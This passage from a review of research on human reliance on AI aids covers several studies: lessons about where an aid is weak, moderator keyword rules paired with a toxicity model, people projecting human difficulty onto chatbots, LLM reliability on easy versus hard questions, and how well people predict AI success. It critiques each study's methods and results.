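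Before people can be taught an aid's weak spots, someone has to find them, and Mozannar and colleagues wrote a program that finds them. The main task in their study was to say whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. Blurring lowered the aid's accuracy from 84% to 78%, close to people's accuracy.

### Finding cases that are worth a lesson

A lesson helps only if it changes what people do, so the program needs data on how they already use the aid. The researchers had 25 people judge pictures first without the aid and then with it, and recorded when they pressed a button to accept its answer. They used the resulting data on 400 pictures to train models that predicted what people would do on the rest.

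The program then looks for groups of similar pictures, called regions, in which one rule ("use the aid" or "ignore the aid") would improve on people's habits. To measure similarity, it uses CLIP, an existing model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with a picture close to the captions that describe it. A region consists of the pictures within some distance of a central point. The program adjusts the centre, the distance and the weight of each number to make the gain as large as possible:

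gain = errors under people's present habits − errors under the rule

Suppose people working alone get 80% right in each of two groups of 100 pictures. In the first group, the aid gets 60% right and people follow it half the time, so they can expect 70 right answers. In the second group, the aid gets only 55% right, but people already ignore it nine times out of ten, so they can expect 77.5. Teaching people to always ignore the aid would raise both scores to 80. The lesson would therefore help four times as much in the first group, even though the aid is worse in the second.

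To describe a region, the program gives a language model (GPT-3.5) captions of 15 pictures from inside the region and 5 from outside, and prompts it for a short summary. It then finds the outside picture that fits the summary best and the inside picture that fits it worst, adds both captions, and prompts the model again. For one region of empty highways at night, the first summary left out the lack of cars, because captions describe only what is in a picture. After the program added a caption of a busy city street at night, the summaries began to mention traffic.

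Participants first read a card that described the aid, its overall accuracy, and any kinds of picture on which its accuracy differed noticeably. In each lesson, they judged a picture with the aid's help and learned whether they and the aid were right. They then saw the description of the region, the rule, how accurate people and the aid were there, and more pictures from it. At the end, they repeated the lessons they got wrong.

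### One task where lessons helped and one where they didn't

The traffic experiment had four groups of 50 people, who judged pictures in sets of 20. During the test, some saw recommendations that displayed the rule and description whenever a picture fell in a known region. A second task used multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The aid, GPT-3.5, gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer.

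| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with aid | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With practice and feedback only | 80.4% | – |

In the traffic task, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the aid without lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Simply following the aid more or less often could not produce a gain this large, because someone who did so without being selective about when would score between 78.5% and 79.0%. Participants must have become better either at choosing when to follow the aid or at spotting blurred traffic lights.

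Mozannar and colleagues favour the first explanation because the group in the last row, which practised with feedback but saw no descriptions or rules, did not improve significantly. But that group was only 2.2 points behind, a difference that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The descriptions were also vague. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which could describe almost any picture in the test. If people did learn where the aid was weak, they may have learned it mainly from the example pictures.

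For the multiple-choice task, the researchers suggest that the lessons failed because the aid was much more accurate than people and its explanations were convincing. The first reason is plausible, since a person who gets 53% right alone should ignore the aid only where it does worse than that. People who used the aid without lessons were also already slightly more accurate than the aid alone. The experiment can't test the second reason, because everyone who had the aid saw its explanations.

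The card may also have taught people what the lessons were meant to teach. Everyone read it, including people who had no lessons, and most of the regions in this task were school or university subjects. Someone who had read that the aid was weak at certain subjects would have had little more to learn from the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the card may have helped the comparison group.

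In the multiple-choice task, when people had no lessons, accuracy was about five points lower with the recommendations, though this could be chance (p = 0.10), and each question took six seconds longer. In the traffic task, accuracy was about four points higher with them, which could also be chance. The researchers conclude that recommendations in this form are not useful, but the traffic result does not rule out a benefit.

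One screen from the multiple-choice task suggests how recommendations can do harm. The aid correctly answers "tooth gap" to a question about what a child might inherit from his father, but the screen also shows a recommendation to ignore the aid because it is often wrong on "various questions on different topics". A rule that holds on average for a region will be wrong for many cases in it, and users may give the rule more weight when it appears beside a specific answer.

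Recommendations may also replace people's judgement. Participants who had taken the traffic lessons pressed the button to accept the aid's answer on 25.5% of pictures without recommendations and on 66.5% with them. With recommendations, their accuracy fell to almost that of the aid alone.

### Moderators' rules for a model

People can also write the rules themselves. Many Reddit moderators already use AutoModerator, a tool that can report every comment containing a listed word. Lai and colleagues combined such lists with a model. In their approach, which they call conditional delegation, a person decides in advance which cases the model may handle alone. Their system reported a comment only if it contained one of the person's keywords and the model classed it as toxic.

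The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Of the 234 online participants in the analysis, about half wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments. The rest wrote rules for Reddit comments, which were out of distribution and where the model did much worse. A quarter of each half had no model and wrote ordinary keyword lists. Everyone could search the comments for a word and read the results, but nobody saw the correct labels or the model's accuracy.

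A good set of rules needs both precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic, and coverage, the number of toxic comments it catches. Suppose one keyword leads to 20 reports, 19 of them correct, and another leads to 400 reports, 240 of them correct. Their average precision is 77.5%. But if no comment contains both keywords, the precision of the whole list is only 62% (259 of 420), because the second keyword produces most of the reports. That keyword also catches 240 of the 259 toxic comments found. To encourage both precision and coverage, Lai and colleagues paid a bonus based on the number of correct reports minus the number of false ones.

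People and the model achieved complementary performance on Wikipedia comments. The rules made the model more precise than it was alone, and people with the model wrote more precise lists and earned larger bonuses than people without it. On Reddit comments, the rules again made the model more precise, but ordinary keyword lists did at least as well. The average precision of individual rules was about the same with or without the model (p = 0.86).

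Higher precision doesn't show that people found the cases on which the model was competent, because precision also rises when more of the comments are toxic. A model might catch 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 10% of the others, whatever words the comments contain. If 10% of all comments are toxic, its precision is 47%. If a person restricts it to comments containing a certain slur, of which 60% are toxic, its precision is 92%, though it is no better at judging those comments. On Reddit, several slurs were such reliable signs of abuse that reporting every comment containing them worked very well without any model.

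The results on Wikipedia comments are better evidence of a useful division of labour. The word "you" would be useless on an ordinary keyword list, but it worked well when combined with the model, because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. A few participants found rules like this, though most chose swear words.

Some participants also saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. On Wikipedia comments, most of these words made good rules. On Reddit comments, only six of them gave higher precision than the model alone, and people who saw the list wrote less precise sets of rules than people who had no model (p = 0.004). Of those who saw the list, 59% chose a listed swear word that often appears in friendly Reddit comments. That word was not among the ten most popular choices of people without the model. The list showed what the model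 used but didn't show where it was right, which was also true of the visible sums in the apartment model.

People's confidence in the model, the time they spent and the number of searches they made did not differ significantly between Wikipedia and Reddit. They seem not to have noticed how much worse the model was on comments unfamiliar to it, although they could read the comments and compare its predictions with their own judgement. Lai and colleagues caution that the two sites differ in other ways. For instance, online workers may know Reddit's language better, which would have helped those who wrote keyword lists without the model.

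### Lessons in caution

Developers who don't know where an aid is weak could still teach people that it makes mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The aid highlighted the words behind each answer. Participants judged ten reviews, did a debugging exercise on eight more, and then judged another ten. In the exercise, they looked for errors in the aid's answers and highlights, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

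The aid was right on 80% of the ordinary reviews but on only half of those in the exercise, because the researchers wanted to encourage a critical attitude. The table shows averages for people who did the exercise.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

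After the exercise, participants used good advice less and were no better at resisting bad advice. Had they become more selective, they would have improved on at least one of these measures without getting worse on the other. In a group that saw the aid's errors first in the exercise, the rate of switching to good advice fell from 43% to 29%, while the rate of resisting bad advice hardly changed (59% before, 61% after).

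He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the aid's weaknesses gave people a bad impression of it. But changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group, so the exercise may not have caused the drop. Participants took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, and tiredness could have made them less willing to reconsider their answers. Their opinion of the aid also stayed the same, since across all groups they estimated both before and after that it had been right on 5.8 out of ten reviews, when it was actually right on eight.

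The exercise didn't link the aid's errors to any particular kind of review, so participants could learn that the aid and its highlights were sometimes wrong, but had little chance to learn when to expect errors.

General caution can lower accuracy, as it did in the earlier example where people overrode the aid equally often on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The literacy lessons that Chiang and Yin gave laypeople would have the same problem if they made people equally wary of every answer.

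Another approach is to teach people about their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by some of the same researchers as the debugging experiment, tested a tutorial that helped people assess themselves more accurately. People who had overrated themselves then relied on the aid more appropriately, but the tutorial could make reliance worse among those who had underrated themselves. The tutorial may have made everyone rely on the aid more, which would help people who had relied on it too little and harm those who had relied on it too much. A tutorial that made people more selective about when to rely on the aid should have helped both groups.

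### Weaknesses that nobody has found

For the traffic lessons, Mozannar and colleagues found the regions in 70% of a collection of pictures and tested people on the other 30%. The test therefore contained the same kinds of picture as the lessons, an advantage that a real user might not have. The researchers' program can find a weakness only from cases with known answers and data on how people handle them, which nobody has for a new kind of case.

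The lessons can also leave out rare cases. In the researchers' tests, a region had to contain at least 1% of the cases. If one picture in 300 shows temporary lights at roadworks, those pictures are too few to form a region, even if the aid gets every one of them wrong. A lower minimum would allow smaller regions, but people would have more lessons to remember, and the program would have fewer examples for judging each rule.

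A new kind of case may also seem to fit an old lesson. Suppose a driver has learned to use the aid in cities during the day, and wildfire smoke then covers the city. She is still in a city during the day, so the lesson would lead her to trust the aid just when it might fail. Even without a matching lesson, she may carry over a higher opinion of the aid in general. In the traffic task, people who had the lessons pressed the button to accept the aid's answer more often than people who had none (25.5% of pictures against 16.5%). Researchers could check for misplaced trust in new conditions by leaving all snowy pictures out of the lessons and including some in the test.

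The moderators' rules are safer in this respect because they list where the model may act, not where it fails. If a comment contains a newly invented insult but none of the listed keywords, human moderators still handle it. But the rules don't protect against a listed word changing meaning, and they may stop working when developers replace the model. Moderators must also handle every comment without a keyword, including many that the model would have judged correctly.

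## Judging a language model by which mathematics problems people find hard

People with no training in using an AI aid still have expectations about where it will fail. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a chatbot can solve her pupils' mathematics homework. If it gets 7 × 8 wrong, she will probably conclude that it can't be trusted with equations, as she would about a pupil. She assumes that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this assumption human projection.

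To test the assumption, researchers need to know how difficult the same tasks are for people and for an AI system. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, point out that earlier research on human-AI interaction estimated the two separately.

### What one mistake reveals about a pupil

Dreyfuss and Raux describe the teacher's reasoning with an "ability model", in which each person or aid has a single level of ability in a subject, θ, and each problem has a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. Designers of school tests use models of this kind to estimate pupils' skill.

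For example, suppose a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. The table shows the probability that the pupil is strong after one answer. The last column shows the same calculation for a chatbot that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good chatbot solves 80% of problems and a poor one solves 40%, regardless of how hard people find them.

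| Result | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance that the chatbot is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 25% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% | 25% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 67% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% | 67% |

A teacher who judges this chatbot as she would judge a pupil will be too discouraged when it gets an easy problem wrong and too impressed when it solves a hard one.

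Projection can also be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person expects a problem to have for the aid as

δ̃ = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

where δ_H is the problem's difficulty for people, δ_A its actual difficulty for the aid, and λ the degree of projection. At λ = 1, the person goes entirely by what people find hard, and at λ = 0 she doesn't project at all.

### Predictions about 414 school problems

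Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured the difficulty of each problem by the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, while people got 67% right. It failed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard. Difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in which problems ChatGPT got right.

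They then asked 911 participants how likely ChatGPT was to have solved each of ten problems, and 222 others how likely a randomly chosen person was to have solved them. Participants tried each problem themselves first and could earn small bonuses for accurate predictions. For each percentage point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their prediction by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. The true figure for people is 1 point, because difficulty is defined as the percentage who fail. The prediction for ChatGPT was therefore about 19 points lower for a problem that 70% of people fail than for one that 10% fail, although its actual accuracy hardly changed.

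On average, participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Participants also expected it to do slightly better than people on the easiest problems, but it did worse.

Dreyfuss and Raux think the slope is smaller for ChatGPT partly because people expect machines to be better at mathematics in general, so it may not mean that people project only about half of human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. This comparison is only suggestive, because someone who makes high predictions overall has less room to vary them.

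In another part of the experiment, participants predicted ChatGPT's performance on a hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and then revised their prediction. Success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised predictions by about 13 points more than success on one that 7% fail. Failure on an easy problem lowered predictions by only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one, over a slightly narrower range of difficulty. Because every prediction was about a hard problem, these results can't show how a failure changes what people expect on easy ones.

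### Using the aid for everything or for nothing

Projection can cause both overuse and underuse, because someone who assumes that an aid has a single level of ability won't expect it to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose a publisher can use either an AI system or its staff to write the answer keys for its mathematics books. If the publisher sees the AI do better than the staff on hard problems, it will infer that the AI is more capable and give it the easy problems too, even if the staff would make fewer mistakes on those. If the publisher first sees the AI fail on easy problems, it will infer that the AI is less capable and not use it for the hard ones, where it would have helped.

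The second mistake can last indefinitely, because a publisher that has stopped using the AI won't see results that could change its mind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully, using the AI for only one kind of problem is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. A choice is stable if it still looks best under the belief about the AI's ability that best explains the results of that choice. They also show that if an AI system improves gradually, people who project will adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

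The researchers tested part of this with 117 participants. People solved 78% of the easy problems, which had a blue border, and 23% of the hard ones, which had a green border. The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants delegated each of 60 problems to either a random person or the AI, and then saw whether that solver had succeeded. Finally, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour.

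| Final choice | Expected number right out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

About half of the participants saw a humanlike AI called Morgan, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" that the researchers described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group (p = 0.016). Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55% compared with 73%, p = 0.046).

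Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that the plainer presentation reduced projection. It also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers controlled for this. By the end, the black-box group's beliefs about the AI's success on easy problems were unrelated to their beliefs about its success on hard ones, as one would expect if they no longer thought of the AI as having a single ability.

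Participants could also have chosen the AI for everything for reasons other than projection. If a participant delegated 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would get at least as many right by luck about 30% of the time. Someone who saw that result could reasonably prefer the AI for both easy and hard problems. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that presentation matters than it does about how many people project.

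The improvement in decisions is also less certain than the drop in full adoption. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group again chose the AI for everything less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore told the 117 participants in the second sample that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level.

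These results also show why how hard a person finds a problem is a poor guide to when to override an aid. A person who expects the AI to fail on hard problems might solve those herself and leave the easy ones to the AI, which is the worst of the four choices given the accuracies in this experiment. Even if the AI did get worse as problems got harder, her own accuracy might fall faster.

### Wrong answers about car seats and baby food

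The last experiment in *Human Learning about AI* concerns Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. People at the website had checked all of Dewey's answers in advance. When a parent asks a question, Dewey finds the most similar question in its collection and displays the answer to it, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask.

Some of these mistakes seem more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but the baby food answer is much stranger because it isn't even about car seats. Dreyfuss and Raux took pairs of mistakes from real conversations, choosing pairs that parents had rated as equally useless but not as equally reasonable for a person to make.

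They then showed five conversations to each of 905 parents and expectant parents. The first three contained useful answers, and the last two contained mistakes. Half of the participants saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones. After each conversation, participants estimated how often the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly.

These estimates dropped 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it (p = 0.045).

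This looks like underuse, because parents rate most of Dewey's answers as very useful. It is less clear that participants reasoned badly, because they didn't know how the chatbot chose its answers, and a system that confuses car seats with baby food might well make more mistakes than one that confuses two questions about car seats. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that strange mistakes are a poor guide to Dewey's quality because it measures similarity differently from people, but they didn't test whether strange mistakes are a sign of other failures.

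They also don't establish whether projection is an error in general. A new user knows very little about what an AI system was trained on, so her experience of people may be the best guide she has. If she ignored it and judged each kind of task separately, she would avoid false conclusions but need to see many more of the system's answers to learn anything. Whether projection helps depends on how closely the system's failures match what people find hard.

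### Easy questions are safer, but not safe

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models did fail more often on problems people find harder. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions, and did practical tasks such as reformatting a list.

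The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on participants' estimates of the percentage of people who would fail it. The anagram "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" scored 50, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. As questions got harder on this scale, the models' accuracy clearly fell on all five kinds of task, except for the BLOOM models on addition.

A user could therefore expect a model to do worse on a long anagram than on a short one, but she couldn't count on it to get the short one right. After discounting for guessing, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it still failed on some very easy ones. The only clear exception was science questions of low to medium difficulty, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

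A model can make most of its errors on easy questions, even if it is much more accurate on them than on hard ones, when users ask far more easy questions. Suppose a model is right on 85% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and a user asks nine easy questions for every hard one. In ten questions, she can expect 1.35 errors on the easy ones and 0.7 on the hard one. If she checks only the answers to hard questions, she will miss about two-thirds of the errors.

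Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. The risk of accepting a wrong answer was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which people can check by comparing the letters. People could tell when a question was hard but still often accepted wrong answers to it. This fits the predictions about ChatGPT, where participants expected it to do worse on hard problems but still expected too much, predicting that it would solve 65% of the problems that most people failed.

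Older models often produced text that didn't answer the question, so users could see that they had failed. Newer models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer. As questions became harder, the newer models' abstention rate rarely rose enough to keep up with their error rate, so users couldn't rely on abstentions as a warning.

### How both results can be true

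ChatGPT's failures on the school problems were unrelated to how hard people find the problems, while the failures that Zhou and colleagues studied were strongly related to human difficulty. The range of questions may partly explain the difference. At most about a quarter of people fail any given problem in the easier half of the school set. Zhou and colleagues included additions of up to 100 digits and graduate-level science questions, which are hard enough that even models that can solve any school problem fail them.

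The range can't explain everything, because ChatGPT also solved about 80% of the school problems that most adults failed. Why people find a question hard probably matters too. An adult may fail a high-school problem because she has forgotten a formula, but the problem needn't be hard for a language model, since the formula appears in many texts. Adding longer numbers or rearranging more letters takes more steps, and both people and models can make a mistake at each step. Neither study tested this explanation. Dreyfuss and Raux measured difficulty by people's actual failures, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a scale based on expected failures.

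The studies agree that language models are unreliable even on the questions people find easiest. ChatGPT, for example, failed about one in five of the easiest school problems. The studies disagree about whether a user should expect more errors as questions get harder, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of question.

These scores are for models from 2020 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, and they note that such models may behave differently. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report mistakes on easy problems by OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, all released in 2024. Because they chose the examples to illustrate the problem, the collection shows that such mistakes still happened, but not how often or whether they could be predicted from how hard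 people find the problems.

None of this establishes how well human difficulty predicts the failures of models in use in late 2026. Repeating the experiment with the same school problems might not settle it. If a newer model solved 410 of the 414, four failures would be too few to reveal a pattern. Researchers would need harder questions, but when almost everyone fails, the human failure rate can't distinguish hard questions from very hard ones. They would have to test specialists instead, or measure difficulty another way, such as by how long a specialist needs.

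### A surprising boundary and an unclear one

If people judge an AI tool by what people find hard, its mistakes on easy tasks should discourage them more than its mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether the difficulty of the failed tasks affects how much people will pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five attempts failed, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

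Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the descriptions themselves. They earned $0.50 for each successful diagram. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this procedure, someone who cares only about her average earnings should bid the amount she expects to earn by using the tool, which is $0.30 if she thinks she has a 60% chance of success.

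Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so people responded to the number of errors. But they bid $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

This is only weak evidence that easy mistakes don't matter more. Anthis and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of about five cents, but seeing two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the experiment could have missed an equally large effect of difficulty. Bids also depended on more than people's opinion of the tool. After watching it succeed nine times out of ten, participants bid as if they had a 54% chance of success, perhaps because they doubted their own descriptions or disliked risk.

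People's questionnaire ratings of how useful they expected AI to be changed less favourably after they saw it make mistakes on easy problems than after mistakes on hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy mistakes also bid less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, so it needs a new test.

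The average bids can't show whether participants learned where the tool failed. Someone who has seen it fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. But her average bid across both kinds might be the same as that of someone who saw the opposite pattern or noticed no pattern.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of the boundary between what an aid can and can't do. Alignment is how well the boundary matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator can multiply large numbers but can't hold a conversation, so its abilities are very unlike a person's. People still use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. An aid that fails on easy tasks may surprise a user at first, but the user can learn to work with it if the pattern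 is easy to see.

In their experiment, both patterns were probably about equally clear. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the errors clustered at one end, and participants could see how complex each diagram was. In the delegation experiment, the coloured borders also made the two kinds of problem easy to tell apart, and most participants found the best way to divide them.

Users may not notice a boundary that depends on a less visible feature. For example, a tool might fail whenever a label contains an unusual character. A user who didn't notice the character would see failures on both simple and complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment with errors of this kind, and they expect people to use such a tool less than one that fails visibly on easy tasks.

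## Predicting a language model's success from a few of its answers

The people who bid on the diagram tool had watched ten attempts at one kind of task. Someone who uses a chatbot for many kinds of tasks, from tax questions to birthday poems, may see it try a particular kind once or never, so she has to guess how well it will do from its answers to other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make this guess.

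### What a person infers from one answer

Vafa and colleagues write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to another question, x′, this belief becomes b(x | x′, f), which the researchers call the human generalization function. Suppose a woman gives a chatbot a 60% chance of translating a clause in her lease correctly, then lowers her estimate to 45% after seeing it mistranslate a recipe. Her b(x | f) is 0.6, and her b(x | x′, f) is 0.45.

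Such beliefs matter because they affect which questions people give to a model. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, measures accuracy on questions that are the same for every model. Vafa and colleagues propose measuring it on the questions that people would choose to give that particular model:

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The sum runs over all questions. h(x | f) is the share of the person's use of the model that is on question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because h depends on the model, one model can answer more questions correctly than another and still score lower.

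They illustrate this with two models that can do arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The table uses an invented set of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (60 questions) | 60 right | 60 right |
| Single-variable calculus (20 questions) | 0 right | 0 right |
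| Multivariable calculus (20 questions) | 0 right | 20 right |
| Accuracy on all 100 | 60% | 80% |
| Questions the user gives it | 60 | 100 |
| Human-deployed performance | 100% | 80% |

The user of model A correctly concludes it can only do arithmetic. The user of model B sees it solve an advanced problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gets 20 wrong answers.

Model B isn't necessarily worse for her, though. She also gets 20 more right answers than she would from model A, so switching leaves her worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps. Human-deployed performance averages over the questions she asks, so it leaves out the value of being able to ask more.

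Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is always possible when the better model correctly answers every question the worse one does and more, provided that the better model fails at least one question and the worse one answers at least one correctly. In their proof, a hypothetical person gives the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. Whether real people choose this badly depends on how they generalize.

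### Most answers changed nobody's mind

The researchers collected 18,972 judgments from people online, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and moral philosophy. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers didn't name the model.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs led to no change in people's beliefs. This is often reasonable, since an answer about a television comedy reveals little about arithmetic. It also means that a user can't learn much about where a model fails from a few answers. To get more data on how beliefs change, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change them. Their collection therefore contains more changes than random pairs would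 produce.

BERT could predict fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs (AUC 0.81), while a rule based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. According to BERT's predictions for random pairs, a wrong answer would change a person's belief about the second question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32%. In one example, seeing a model answer an easy question about colours correctly would probably not affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it fail would. A teacher would judge a pupil the same way, and the pattern fits the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux describe.

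Some of the resulting expectations were wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after they swapped places. Participants who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer an almost identically worded question, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly immoral.

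### Larger models and costly mistakes

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's beliefs matched the questions each could answer. For one question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. Believing in right answers and doubting wrong ones both raise the score, and α sets how much the wrong ones count. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible one, so that a perfect match scores 1. Each α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when her belief is at least α/(1 + α). For someone who wants to be 50% sure, α is 1. For someone who wants to be 99% sure, because mistakes would be very costly, it is 99.

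| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models in the first two columns and worst in the last, where the much smaller Alpaca scored best. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

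The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because no participant judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. The researchers put 500 random pairs of questions to each model and used BERT to estimate what people would have believed. BERT was given the two questions and whether the model got the first one right, but not the model's answer. A more accurate model therefore gets higher estimated beliefs simply because it answers more of the first questions correctly.

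This alone could produce the reversal. Suppose people give a model a 65% chance of answering any new question correctly after they see it get one right, and a 55% chance after they see it get one wrong. Their average estimate will be 64% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 60% for one that is right half the time. If success on one question is unrelated to success on the next, each model's average will be the same on the questions it fails. With α at 99, the score depends mostly on how much people doubt the model on those questions, so it will be lower for the better model.

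But the better model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, and the worse one gets 50 wrong. If people relied on each model in proportion to their belief, they would accept 6.4 wrong answers from the better model and 30 from the worse one. This advantage is hard to see in the score because the division removes most of the effect of failing less often.

The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last column is also only 0.013. Both scores imply that people would give roughly a 60% chance of success to questions the model fails. At 60%, a person who wanted to be 99% sure would use neither model. It is more worrying that one answer does so little to warn people about questions that any of these models will fail.

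In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, participants saw answers from both people and models without knowing which were which. Their predictions about people were more accurate than their predictions about models. When they were confident that a person would get the next question right, that person usually did, but their confidence was less reliable when the answers came from a model.

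### Foreseeing a failed landing

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference using a computer game that doesn't involve language. The player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. The 119 participants, students in Zurich, first played 30 rounds and landed successfully in about one round in ten. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of each of 40 recorded attempts and predicted how it would end. An AI system had flown 20 of the attempts and a human operator the other 20, and each had succeeded 60% of the time. The table shows the results for participants who knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

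| | AI | Human operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful landings that participants foresaw | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings that participants foresaw | 54.2% | 65.9% |

Participants predicted failure for 54% of the AI's failed landings and 38% of its successful ones, a difference of 16 points. The difference was 36 points for the human operator. Participants' predictions about the AI were right about 59% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success.

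They were worse at predicting the AI, but estimated that they had done equally well on both sets of recordings. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves thought they were better at predicting, but they weren't.

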